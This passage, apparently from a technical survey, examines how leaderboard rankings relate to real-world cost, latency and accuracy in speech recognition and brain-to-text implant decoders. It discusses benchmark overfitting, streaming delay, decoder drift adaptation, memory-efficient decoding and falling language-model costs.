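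Errors in the official transcripts are a more awkward problem for the highest-ranked models. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) looked for places in VoxPopuli, a dataset of European Parliament speech, where four recognisers all disagreed with the official transcript in the same way. They flagged about 3% of the words, and in a hand-checked subset, 93% of the flags matched a human correction. A recogniser that transcribes the audio accurately should lose points at these places.

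Several of the top-ranked systems leave out spoken words that are missing from the benchmark's official transcripts. In one clip the speaker audibly begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the official transcript omits "Thank you". Six of the eleven models tested omitted it too, including Cohere Transcribe, Canary Qwen and Parakeet TDT v2. When a generic synthetic voice read the same sentence, all eleven included the phrase, so the models can evidently transcribe it. The six seem to recognise the sound of the benchmark's recordings and match its transcripts instead of what was said.

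Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird report in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that the models that behave this way reproduce 18–30% of the wrong transcripts. A model that reproduced 30% would gain about 0.9 points on VoxPopuli over one that reproduced none, and 0.11 points on the average of all eight sets, which is twice the gap between first and second place.

The leaderboard's maintainers have responded by adding information without changing the default ranking. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) introduced 11 private test sets in May, which developers can't tune to directly. The default average excludes them, partly because the two companies that supplied them also sell speech data to developers. Visitors can include them to see how the ranking changes. Later that year, the maintainers added a tab showing how closely each model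 fits the benchmarks.

The speed differences are much more reliable. Parakeet is faster than Granite Speech 4.0 by more than any quirk of the test sets could explain. Someone choosing between two systems a tenth of a point apart in error rate would do better to compare their RTFx than their ranking.

### What it costs to transcribe speech as it happens

Every system in the ranking receives complete recordings. Live captions have to be produced while people are still speaking, so the usual workaround is to feed a recogniser short chunks of audio as they arrive. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) explains that this often lowers accuracy because the model learned from whole recordings, and the shorter the chunks, the less they resemble those recordings.

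How much accuracy is lost depends mainly on how long the system can wait. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) found that the same recogniser got 13.38% of English words wrong on the company's internal tests when allowed a delay of 400 milliseconds, and 11.78% when given complete recordings. This relative increase of 13.6% is slightly larger than the relative increase from first to tenth place on the leaderboard in March.

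The streaming penalty shrinks when the recogniser can wait for more audio. *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026) fine-tuned matching versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter recogniser on GigaSpeech, a mix of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos. The offline version had a WER of 10.16%, and the streaming version, which received the audio in two-second chunks, had 10.32–10.35%. A two-second wait is short for a lecture transcript but would be irritating in a conversation.

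Voxtral Realtime was designed for streaming from the start, and its developers report offline-level accuracy with a delay of under a second. This seems to conflict with the Qwen result, although the two teams used different models and recordings. The meaning of "offline-level" also depends on the offline system used for comparison.

*Decode Early, Verify Late* (2026) keeps the offline model instead. The server starts transcribing while the person is still talking, then checks its drafts against the full recording. Across five recognisers, including Whisper Large v3, WER stayed within 0.13 points of ordinary offline decoding, and 95–100% of the final transcripts matched the offline ones character for character. They also arrived 1.5 to 7.3 times sooner. For a voice assistant, which needs a complete request before it can act, this nearly removes the trade-off between accuracy and delay. It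 helps someone reading captions less, because the accuracy figures apply only to the final transcript and the reader needs the words before then. The early drafts probably also increase the server's computing load.

The shortest delays still seem to raise error rates. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a conversational model that also transcribes its user, and reports its results on the leaderboard's eight English test sets. The model's average WER was 8.28% with 160-millisecond chunks and 9.02% with 80-millisecond chunks. That difference of 0.74 points is larger than the gap between first and tenth place. At the faster setting, the model would have ranked below all 25 systems in Srivastav and colleagues' condensed table, and the ranking would not have reflected its ability to respond while the user was still speaking.

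## Does a record set offline carry over to real-time, everyday use?

In the few cases where anyone has checked, a decoder that did better on recordings also did better with a live user. The error rates carry over much less well. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report that the man from their 2024 study used his speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. His newest decoder got 99.2% of words right when he repeated sentences from a screen. Over all his home use, only 53.3% of his own sentences came out completely correct.

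### What changes when a decoder runs live

Contest entrants decode stored recordings offline. A live decoder can use only the input it has received so far, although it can wait briefly for more. The home system waits 160 milliseconds so that it can smooth each moment of the signal using the activity just after it, and it collects input in 80-millisecond batches. Card and colleagues estimate that words therefore appear 160–240 milliseconds late.

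A live decoder also needs a real-time factor below 1. If it produces new probabilities every 80 milliseconds but takes 100 milliseconds to compute them, the text falls 15 seconds behind over a minute of speech.

The user is the hardest part to reproduce offline. A recording stays the same whatever the decoder does, but a person who sees a wrong word may slow down or speak more carefully, which changes the signal. *From Neurons to Conversation* warns that late or inconsistent feedback can disturb the brain's predictions about its own speech and make control worse. Users can also improve with practice. In *A Wireless Brain-Machine Interface for Real-Time Speech Synthesis* (2009), a volunteer with near-total paralysis controlled a synthesiser that played each decoded sound within 50 milliseconds. The volunteer's success rate at producing three vowels rose from 45% to 70% between the first and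 last blocks of trials.

Finally, the signals drift, and a live decoder meets each new day before anyone has labelled data from it.

### The time-masked Transformer

Feghhi and colleagues, who objected to the 2024 entries, built a decoder meant to meet these conditions. They started from a causal version of the organisers' GRU and found that it began to memorise its training data early on. To counter this, they hid large parts of each recording during training, so the network had to predict the phonemes from the rest.

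The method, called time masking, places 20 masks at random. Each covers between 0 and 7.5% of the recording, or 3.75% on average, and masks may overlap. A given moment escapes one mask with a probability of about 0.9625, so the average share hidden is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0375)^{20} \approx 0.53$$

They also replaced the GRU with a small causal Transformer that takes in 100 milliseconds of activity at a time, without overlap. These are the results on the '24 test with a 3-gram language model, averaged over ten training runs:

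| Decoder | WER |
|---|---|
| Causal baseline | 15.25% |
| With a learning-rate schedule and log-transformed input | 15.20% |
| With time masking as well | 12.46% |
| With a Transformer instead of the GRU | 12.27% |

Time masking produced 2.74 of the 2.98 points of improvement. The switch to a Transformer gained only 0.19 points, which could be chance, but it made the decoder cheaper to run:

| | Causal baseline | Masked Transformer |
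|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 56.7 million | 12.9 million |
| Peak graphics memory | 5.17 GiB | 3.33 GiB |
| Operations per second of input | 635 million | 499 million |
| Beam search per sentence | 0.059 s | 0.016 s |
| Time per training epoch | 26.7 s | 14.0 s |
| Training epochs | 73 | 600 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Multiplying the last two rows gives about 32 minutes of training for the baseline and 140 minutes for the new model. Most of that time falls on researchers, before anyone uses the decoder. The savings in the other rows recur with every sentence the model decodes.

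An entrant who cared only about WER would have had little reason to try the Transformer once masking was in place. The 2024 winners had tried Transformers and reported more than twice the baseline's phoneme error rate. Design details seem to matter a lot. When Feghhi and colleagues switched their network to a more common way of representing the order of its inputs, WER rose by a relative 24%.

### "Online" and "offline" language models

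The 12.27% comes from what Feghhi and colleagues call the online language-model setup, in which a 3-gram table guides the beam search. Their offline setup is the benchmark's usual one, which uses the 5-gram tables and OPT 6.7B.

| Encoder | Online setup | Offline setup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal baseline | 15.25% | 11.12% | 4.13 points |
| Masked Transformer | 12.27% | 8.54% | 3.73 points |

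The new encoder improved results by 2.98 points in the online setup and 2.58 in the offline one, but the heavier language models improved them more with either encoder. The heavier models also needed more memory, so the team, which ran most of its experiments on a server with 125 GiB, rented one with 512 GiB for the offline results.

The 8.54% is lower than the bidirectional baseline's average of about 9.7%, so a causal encoder can beat one that sees the whole sentence. But the same improvements might have helped a bidirectional encoder.

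"Offline" is slightly misleading because the home system runs language models of this kind live. It shows provisional words as the user tries to speak, then reprocesses the whole sentence with an unpruned n-gram table and a large language model. With the newest decoder, this final step took a median of 1.8 seconds. Sentences of under 20 words took 1.2 seconds, and longer ones took 5.2. The practical differences between the two setups are therefore memory use and a pause after each sentence, which may be tolerable when writing an email but awkward in a fast-moving conversation.

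Switching the home system from a GRU to a better encoder, a Transformer, also shortened the wait. The encoder's share of the final step fell from 772 to 85 milliseconds, and the language-model stage fell from 1,921 to 1,623 milliseconds even though nobody had changed it. In the published peer-review correspondence for *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface*, the researchers suggest that more accurate phoneme probabilities leave the beam search with fewer alternatives to explore. That might also explain why beam search ran faster with the masked Transformer, which Feghhi and colleagues left as an open question.

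### Drift and how DietCORP corrects it

In 2023, Willett and colleagues dealt with drift by having participant T12 record 260–480 new training sentences each evaluation day, which took about 41 minutes. Including breaks and training, the decoder took 140 minutes on average to prepare. The 23.8% word error rate doesn't reflect this preparation time.

Feghhi and colleagues tested what happens without new labelled data. They trained the masked Transformer on T12's earlier recording days and tested it on later ones, with and without an adaptation method called DietCORP:

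| Test | Without adaptation | With DietCORP |
|---|---|---|
| 15 training days, 5 later test days | 23.89–32.28% | 22.91–23.98% |
| 12 training days, 8 later test days | 30.75–64.86% | 26.97–30.53% |

The ranges cover the test days. In the five-day test, the word error rate rose to 32.28% without adaptation but stayed nearly constant with DietCORP. In the eight-day test, the unadapted decoder got nearly two thirds of words wrong at its worst.

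DietCORP uses the decoder's own output as training material. After each sentence, it works like this:

1. The encoder and language model produce a sentence in the usual way. DietCORP treats this sentence as if it were the correct transcript.
2. It makes 64 copies of the neural recording and alters each one with random noise, a shift in the signal's baseline and a new set of time masks.
3. It makes one small adjustment to the encoder so that all 64 copies become more likely to produce that sentence.
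4. It keeps the adjusted encoder for the next sentence.

The adjustment has roughly this form:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{64}\sum_{z=1}^{64} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CTC}}\big(f_\theta(a_z(x)),\, \hat{y}\big)$$

Here *x* is the recording, *a*<sub>z</sub> is one of the random alterations, *f* is the encoder, *ŷ* is the decoded sentence and η is the step size. The weights θ are only those of the encoder's input layer, because drift changes the incoming signals more than it changes how sounds make up words, and because adjusting a whole network from its own guesses can quickly ruin it.

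The method works because the language model corrects some of the encoder's mistakes. If drift makes the encoder read a G as a K, the language model may still produce "glasses", and DietCORP then trains the encoder to decode the new pattern as G. DietCORP's predecessor, CORP, which Fan and colleagues designed for decoding handwriting, does the same with up to 200 adjustments per sentence and a store of old data. DietCORP takes 18 milliseconds per sentence and 1.39 GiB of graphics memory. With the baseline GRU it would take 28 milliseconds and 2.91 GiB, so the smaller encoder also makes adaptation faster and less memory-intensive.

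The danger is that DietCORP trains the encoder towards the language model's mistakes, as it would if the translator from the earlier example said "glosses" and the system printed "glasses". The method evidently tolerates many errors, since about a quarter of the words it learned from in these tests were wrong. But T12 was reading ordinary conversational sentences, and someone who often uses rare words could fare worse.

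In the drift test, the unadapted decoder's WER was about twice the benchmark's headline figure of 12.27%, even on the best of the later days. Part of the gap comes from having fewer training days and harder sentences, since the baseline gets about 21% of words wrong on validation sentences and 15% on the hidden test. Another part comes from the benchmark supplying training sentences from every test day, which means its scores are for a recently recalibrated decoder.

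All these results come from recordings of one person. The 3-gram table still takes about 60 GB, which rules out most portable devices, though later decoders have reduced this. The beam search can also revise words it has already shown, which is a nuisance on a screen but a bigger problem for a synthesiser that has already spoken them.

### FALCON: scoring each later day

Brain-to-Text '24 returns a single word error rate for all its test days, so Feghhi and colleagues had to build their drift test from the training and validation sentences. The FALCON benchmark (Karpowicz et al., 2024) includes stability in its score.

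*NeuroLens* (2026) describes a task called M2, in which a decoder must estimate how fast a monkey's fingers were moving in two dimensions, using electrode recordings from its brain as it reached for targets. The 13 recording sessions took place on 8 days over a 36-day span. Entrants train on the first four days and are ranked only on the last four, three of which came three to four weeks after the training data ended. The decoder must be causal, meaning it can't use future signals. Entrants may calibrate with a small amount of data from each new day, and the benchmark distinguishes methods that need only the neural signals from those that also need the correct movements. This distinction is useful because a paralysed user can supply the signals without effort.

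The score for each day is *R*²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (v_t - \hat{v}_t)^2}{\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2}$$

A perfect decoder scores 1, one that always predicts the average velocity scores 0, and one with worse predictions scores below 0. FALCON averages the scores from the four later days and reports the earlier days' scores only for reference.

Decoding is much harder on later days. *BCIJelly* (2026), which describes a software platform for comparing decoders, lists *R*² values on M2 of 0.09 to 0.52 for five methods tested within a single day and 0.08 to 0.21 for six other methods tested across days. The methods differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of drift alone.

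NoMAD, which was designed to cope with drift, performed best of the five within a day. *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2026) tested it on 1,356 pairs of sessions from other recordings, training on one session of each pair and testing on the other. NoMAD had a negative *R*² in 65.6% of the pairs, and two other established methods did in 62.2% and 71.8%. The paper proposes a rival method, so its comparison may favor that method, but even the rival had a median *R*² of only 0.24.

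FALCON addresses one of the gaps between offline and live decoding. But it uses recordings, so it can't show how a user would react to a decoder's mistakes, and finger movements are quite different from speech.

### Decoders that people have used live

These are results from people using speech implants in real time to produce prompted text, except that the speed for the 2024 system comes from conversation:

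| System | Vocabulary | Words per minute | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Metzger, 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% |
| Card, 2024 | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| Card, 2026, speaking aloud | 125,000 | 31 | under 1% |
| Card, 2026, mouthing silently | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

The figures for Metzger and colleagues' system, which records from the brain's surface, come from the review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The three Card rows describe the same man, T15, so the improvement from 23.8% to under 1% reflects better software but also a different person, twice as many electrodes and a slower speaking rate.

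The last two rows give some evidence of what a user wants. T15 could choose how to speak, and over time he moved from speaking aloud to mouthing silently. Mouthing led to at least three times as many errors, but it was about 60% faster and he found it less tiring. A ranking by WER would have put speaking aloud first. He could correct mistakes on the screen afterwards, which presumably made them easier to accept.

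T15's results may not carry over to other people. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) lists a live study by Jude and colleagues whose participant had long been locked in and unable to speak. The word error rate was 22% with a 50-word vocabulary and 48% at best with an open one.

Delay matters more for implants that produce sound instead of text. The streaming implant that Littlejohn and colleagues reported in 2025 decodes brain activity in 80-millisecond steps. Yang and colleagues present this figure as the system's update interval, and the delay between an attempt to speak and the resulting sound can be longer. A voice-synthesis implant from the same year turns brain signals into sound in less than 10 milliseconds, according to the review *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*. Its user can hear the voice while speaking and adjust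 it. The review adds that nobody has yet established how well the implant works over long periods of daily use.

Skipping the text stage lowers accuracy, at least offline. *Brain2Speech-Net* (Chandra, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of turning T12's recordings into synthetic speech, using a speech recogniser to count the word errors. Going through text and a large language model gave a WER of 20.6%, but the systems that went through text ran slower than real time, with real-time factors above 1.8. Direct synthesis had a real-time factor of 0.53 and a WER of 47.2%. Going through text probably doesn't have to be this slow, since the home system finalises a short sentence in little more than a second. But a user who wants the language model's corrections before the words are spoken aloud has to wait until the sentence is over.

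### Does offline accuracy predict live performance?

The best evidence that offline gains carry over to everyday use comes from T15, whose home system switched to a Transformer trained on his stored recordings around 600 days after his surgery. Card and colleagues saw no temporary drop in performance, and T15 told them that accuracy had clearly improved. They did not formally compare the two decoders with repeated tests. They think the change went smoothly because speech decoding is "quasi-open loop", meaning that the user says a whole sentence much as he would anyway, instead of steering the output from moment to moment as he would a cursor. If so, a recording is a fairly good substitute for a live speaker, and the user's reaction to the output matters less for text than for synthesised sound or cursor control.

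An earlier offline result also correctly suggested that live performance could improve. When Willett and colleagues reprocessed their live data from 2023 with a better language model, the word error rate fell from 23.8% to 17.4%. They concluded that large improvements were still possible, and the next year Card and colleagues reported 97.5% accuracy in live use. The new participant also had more electrodes, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the language model.

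Offline tests are less reliable for predicting the error rate itself. Willett and colleagues also tried test sentences recorded closer in time to the training sentences, and WER fell again, from 17.4% to 11.8%. Much of an offline score can therefore depend on how the organisers divide the recordings. With a 3-gram model, the causal baseline gets 15.25% of words wrong on the '24 test, but the same kind of decoder and language model, used live by the same participant, got 23.8% wrong. The benchmark lets the network train on days after the one it is decoding, which no live decoder can do.

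Prompted sentences are also easier than everyday speech, even when the decoder runs live in both cases. T15's own sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors were independent, about 92% of such sentences would be completely correct at 99.2% word accuracy, and 68% at the 96.5% he achieved when mouthing silently. In fact, 53.3% were completely correct. He corrected another 12.9% on the screen and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, which to him meant that at least two thirds of the words were right.

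Most of the home use came before the Transformer, which explains part of the shortfall. Some of the rest came from a bug in the software that recalibrated the decoder in the background. Accuracy rose immediately when the team fixed the bug on day 412, according to the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. A benchmark that tests only the decoder would not have revealed the bug.

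The decoder's accuracy also depended on what T15 chose to say. He told the researchers that it did worse on sentences of three words or fewer, where the language model has little context. He attributed most of the completely wrong sentences to "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". An entrant scored on contest sentences gets no credit for handling that. Everyday users also do other things while they talk. In *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, people with surface implants controlled an avatar by attempting speech and gestures, and the decoders did better when their training data included simultaneous attempts as well as separate ones.

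A home system must also recognise when its user is not speaking. In the benchmark, every trial has a cue to begin. At home, T15's decoder ran all day and sometimes produced nonsense sentences while he was asleep. According to the peer-review correspondence, it produced 3,714 such outputs when he seemed to be tired or asleep, compared with 139,364 sentences when he was alert.

The system was still useful. T15 produced almost two million words with it, at an average of 56 per minute, and kept a full-time job. His head-operated mouse had allowed him about six words per minute. Daily recalibration took at most 20 sentences, compared with hundreds for T12, because the decoder kept training in the background on sentences that T15 had marked as correct. Unlike DietCORP, it therefore did not rely on its own output being right. It also saved an update only if the new version did better on sentences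 set aside for testing. But its four networked computers filled a wheeled cart, a carer needed about 20 minutes to set it up each day, and T15 could not take it out of the house.

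## Do the costs fall once a record has been set?

Brain-to-text decoding partly supports a common defence of accuracy contests. The defence is that someone has to show what is possible first, so entrants should pursue the lowest error rate, and smaller and faster versions will follow. The organisers' 2024 decoder needed about 320 GB of memory to get 9.7% of words wrong, and by March 2026 a decoder that needed less than 10 GB did slightly better. But the people who cut the memory had set out to cut it, and the lowest published error rates still come mostly from running ten or more decoders.

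The defence is that the cost of reaching a given error rate falls over time, and that this happens by itself, so contests don't need to reward it. The first claim is largely true, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

### How LightBeam does without the huge table

The baseline decoder's graph of word sequences can't include a large language model, so the decoder uses OPT only after the search has finished. Until then, it relies on the n-gram table alone to keep the right sentence among the candidates, which is why such a large table helps.

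LightBeam, by Feghhi and colleagues, brings a language model in earlier. On the '24 recordings it works like this:

1. Every 100 milliseconds, the search extends up to 1,000 partial sentences. It drops any that can't form a word in the pronunciation dictionary or that have fallen too far behind the leader.
2. When a candidate completes a word, a 4-gram table of only 4.9 GB scores it. If several words sound the same, such as "there" and "they're", LightBeam keeps up to three spellings.
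3. Once a second, Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, scores every distinct partial sentence, and its score replaces the table's.
4. At the end, Llama scores the complete sentences, trying a full stop, a question mark and an exclamation mark on each.

The replacement in step 3 changes a candidate's total score *S* as follows:

$$S \leftarrow S + 1.2 \log P_{\text{Llama}} - 0.8 \log P_{\text{4-gram}}$$

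Suppose the user wants their glasses and the encoder leans towards "classes". With invented log-probabilities, and the encoder's score already weighted, the totals might be:

| Candidate | Encoder | 4-gram | Total before | Llama | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| could you bring my classes | −3.0 | −10.0 | −11.0 | −9.0 | −13.8 |
| could you bring my glasses | −4.2 | −9.5 | −11.8 | −7.0 | −12.6 |

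"Classes" ranks first until Llama is applied, and then "glasses" does. When corrections come every second instead of once at the end of the sentence, the small table only has to keep the right candidate in the search until the next correction.

Feghhi and colleagues compared LightBeam with the standard decoder using the organisers' own encoders. The '25 error rates are for the private part of the test:

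| | '24, standard | '24, LightBeam | '25, standard | '25, LightBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 9.71% | 9.37% | 6.72% | 6.47% |
| Memory | 322.9 GB | 9.4 GB | 317.8 GB | 11.6 GB |
| Graphics memory | 9.0 GB | 5.6 GB | 18.1 GB | 5.8 GB |
| Real-time factor | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

LightBeam cut memory use by a factor of 34 on '24 and 27 on '25 and improved accuracy a little, but it increased processing time. On the RTX 5090 graphics card that the team used, a ten-second sentence from the '24 test takes about 1.4 seconds to process instead of 0.5, and because that encoder is bidirectional, the whole wait comes after the user has finished. Consulting Llama less often shortens the wait but raises the error rate. Words already on the screen may also change when Llama's scores come in. These drawbacks seem small next to needing a machine with 320 GB of memory, but LightBeam still needs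 more time in order to use less memory, and a ranking by word error rate (WER) measures neither.

The saving also took time to arrive. LightBeam appeared 21 months after the '24 contest closed in June 2024. Feghhi and colleagues suggest that researchers neglected the alternative because most open-source software for this kind of search supports only n-gram models. The technique came from speech recognition, where Hori and colleagues described it in January 2025 without releasing code.

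For their record, Feghhi and colleagues returned to the methods of the 2024 winners. They merged ten decoders, all of which used future input, and got 5.01% on the '24 test, whereas a single causal encoder with LightBeam got 8.08%. Memory use stays modest because the ten can share one 4-gram table and the merging model, Llama 3.1 8B, takes about 4 GB at four bits per parameter. Time is a bigger problem. The single decoder had a real-time factor of 0.10, so running ten in a row would take about as long as the sentence, before any merging.

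### What the last third of a point costs

BEST is a decoder described by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* Its encoder estimates both phonemes and letters, and a small network combines the two. The result goes into the upper layers of Whisper small, one of OpenAI's speech recognisers, as if it had come from audio, and Whisper writes the sentence. An n-gram table can then re-rank the candidates. Feng and colleagues tested three versions:

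| Version | Memory | WER, '24 test | WER, '25 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No external language model | 5 GiB | 12.61% | 5.17% |
| With a 4-gram table | 32 GiB | 6.54% | 1.96% |
| With a 5-gram table | 320 GiB | 6.19% | 1.62% |

On the '25 test, the 4-gram table reduces error by 3.21 points and takes 27 GiB of memory, or about 8 GiB per point. Moving to the 5-gram table reduces error by another 0.34 points and takes 288 GiB, or about 850 GiB per point, which is about a hundred times as much.

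A difference of 0.34 points is one word in about 290. At 56 words a minute, the average speed of the man who used his implant at home, the 5-gram table would prevent about one wrong word every five minutes of continuous talking. Under the formula for a user's preferences, the larger table is worth having only if the user would give up less than about 0.0012 points of accuracy to save a gigabyte.

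On a leaderboard, the same 0.34 points can change a system's rank. BIT had scored 1.76% on the '25 test by merging 29 networks. If the figures refer to the same part of the test, BEST does better than that with the 5-gram table and worse with the 4-gram.

Feng and colleagues built BEST to be cheap, yet the headline results in their abstract, 6.19% and 1.62%, both belong to the 320 GiB version. The version that suits a small device is the one without a table. They ran it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 GB of memory, where it took 216 milliseconds per sentence and 2.79 GiB, compared with 1,190 milliseconds and 7.23 GiB for BIT's end-to-end version. Its 5.17% is less than half of BIT's 11.06% in the same setting, which is a large improvement in its own right. (The claim that BEST has under 4% of its rivals' parameters is harder to accept, because the total given for BEST is smaller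 than Whisper small alone.)

The low error rate with the 4-gram table may not carry over to a patient's own sentences. On the '25 validation sentences, BEST had a WER of 6.81% with no table and 2.92% with the 4-gram. A 5-gram table that Feng and colleagues label "mismatched" lowered it only to 6.24%. The text used to build a table evidently matters far more than the length of its entries. The 4-gram they cite is a public file whose name lists wiki, news and Switchboard text, and about 70% of the '25 sentences came from Switchboard. If the file includes the conversations that the test prompts came from, part of the drop from 5.17% to 1.96% comes from building the table on text that contains the test sentences.

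### Why larger decoders did not do better

Feng and colleagues also replaced Whisper small with other models. This table shows each model's best result from several ways of training it, on '25 validation sentences and without an n-gram table:

| Model that writes the text | Parameters | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 34 million | 28.45% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 21.83% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 6.81% |
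| Whisper medium | 769 million | 13.09% |
| Aero1-Audio | 1.5 billion | 8.30% |
| Qwen2 | 1.5 billion | 9.38% |
| Whisper large | 1.55 billion | 14.60% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10.52% |

Whisper small beat a model more than thirty times its size. The exact relationship between model size and error rate is doubtful, because the error rate falls by two thirds between two neighbouring sizes of Whisper and then nearly doubles at the next size.

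That could mean that the team had tuned the rest of the system to Whisper small, but two other groups saw something similar. BIT's larger language models generally did worse than its smaller ones. In a single-decoder version of the MAS-BIT team's system, replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one raised WER on the '24 test from 10.23% to 12.48%.

The likely reason is the shortage of recordings. A model that learns to decode brain signals from some 10,000 sentences can easily fit the noise in the recordings, and a larger model can fit more of it. Size does less harm when the model only scores English text. LightBeam uses Llama in this way, and increasing Llama from one billion parameters to three billion cut WER on '24 validation sentences from 14.17% to 13.82%, but used 3.7 GB more graphics memory and made no reliable difference on '25.

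For models that read brain signals directly, a contest that ranks by accuracy alone can favour the design that uses fewer resources. Feng and colleagues warn that this may change when researchers have more data.

### Merging drafts inside one system

MAS-BIT, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, has no n-gram table. Two pretrained encoders process the recording, and one language model with 1.7 billion parameters does three jobs, with a small set of extra weights for each. It drafts one sentence from the encoders' internal features and another from their phoneme probabilities, then writes the final version from both drafts and the features. The drafts reach the last stage as weighted mixtures of the 16 most likely tokens at each position, so if "classes" is slightly more likely than "glasses" in the first draft, the last stage still receives "glasses" as an alternative. Passing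 on only the chosen words raised WER on the '24 test by 0.23 points.

MAS-BIT's approach resembles the merging that won the 2024 contest, but it uses two drafts instead of ten and a small shared model instead of GPT-3.5. On the '24 test, a single decoder with the same information had an error rate 3.06 points higher than MAS-BIT's. A version that made the same number of passes without specialised roles was 0.23 points worse than MAS-BIT, so most of the benefit seems to come from drafting and revising.

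Zhang and colleagues measured three systems on the '24 test with one A40, a data-centre graphics card:

| System | WER | Memory | Graphics memory | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cascade with BIT's encoder | 7.88% | 321.8 GiB | 25.2 GiB | 2.3 s |
| LightBeam with BIT's encoder | 8.07% | 17.2 GiB | 12.6 GiB | 3.0 s |
| MAS-BIT | 6.93% | 12.7 GiB | 8.6 GiB | 1.3 s |

MAS-BIT comes first in every column. On a desktop computer with an RTX 4090, it took just under half a second per sentence, while the cascade did not fit in the machine's memory. The comparison slightly favors MAS-BIT because BIT's developers never released the encoders behind their best cascade. That cascade was more accurate than MAS-BIT on this test, though not on the public part of '25.

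The delay is harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues tested MAS-BIT only on recordings. Its encoders need the complete sentence, and its final stage cannot start until both drafts are ready. The half-second delay therefore begins when the user finishes the sentence, and no text appears before then.

### A cheap path and a contest path

*BrainWhisperer* (Boccato, Olak and Ferrante, 2026) gives an unusually clear view of what the ranking rewards, because it adapts Whisper to brain recordings and builds both a fast decoder and a slow one on the same encoder. On the fast path, Whisper's own decoder writes the sentence, which takes about 50 milliseconds and 2 GB of graphics memory. On the slow path, phoneme probabilities go through the usual 5-gram search and rescoring, which takes about 750 milliseconds and 300 GB of memory.

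The fast path had a word error rate of 8.7% on the '25 test, compared with 5.2% for the slow path. Boccato and colleagues designed the fast path for private use on a patient's own device. Because the contest judged entries only on word error rate, they entered an extended version of the slow path, which came fourth out of 466 teams.

### Falling prices and rising bills for language models

Language models provide a bigger test of whether costs fall after a record, because their developers sell them at published prices. The research group Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching leading models' scores fell on six benchmarks. Matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. Across all the scores, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls came in the most recent year, and Epoch AI cautions that those may not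 last.

Those are prices per token, and newer models often write far more tokens of reasoning before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied the price of a token by the number of tokens each model used, which gives the cost of running a whole test. They fitted this equation to prices from April 2024 to November 2025:

$$\log(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t$$

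Here *t* is time in years, and β₂ measures how fast the cost changes when the score stays the same. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain. For models on the Pareto frontier of score and price, the results were:

| Test | Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
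| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The last interval includes the possibility of no fall. Restricting the sample to frontier models also makes progress look faster. With every model included, the fall on GPQA-Diamond was 3.8-fold.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both trends are possible because they describe different scores. Suppose the price of any fixed score falls 8-fold a year, while each year's record costs four times as much as the last:

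| | Cost of scoring 70% | Cost of scoring 80% | Cost of scoring 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $100 (record) | – | – |
| Second year | $12.50 | $400 (record) | – |
| Third year | $1.56 | $50 | $1,600 (record) |

The cost of reaching a score of 70% falls every year, but the cost of always having the best model rises. In the second year, the new record score costs 32 times as much to reach as the first year's record score does that same year.

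When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, frontier scores on GPQA-Diamond improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the other two tests. Cost rose over time in these data, so estimates of how much progress was associated with higher spending are approximate.

The team also estimated where the savings came from by looking at open models, which anyone can host, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Among these models, the cost of a fixed GPQA-Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves about 3.2 for better algorithms. The faster fall among all models probably reflects companies cutting their margins to compete. These companies pay for their own computing and lose customers to cheaper rivals, so they have reasons to economise apart from benchmarks.

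Some records on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems, have been very expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on its o3 model at the high setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra set a record of 62.7% on the newest test in the series, in a run that cost $26,098. The model scored 99.9% for $18,817 when it used software that preserved its reasoning between moves.

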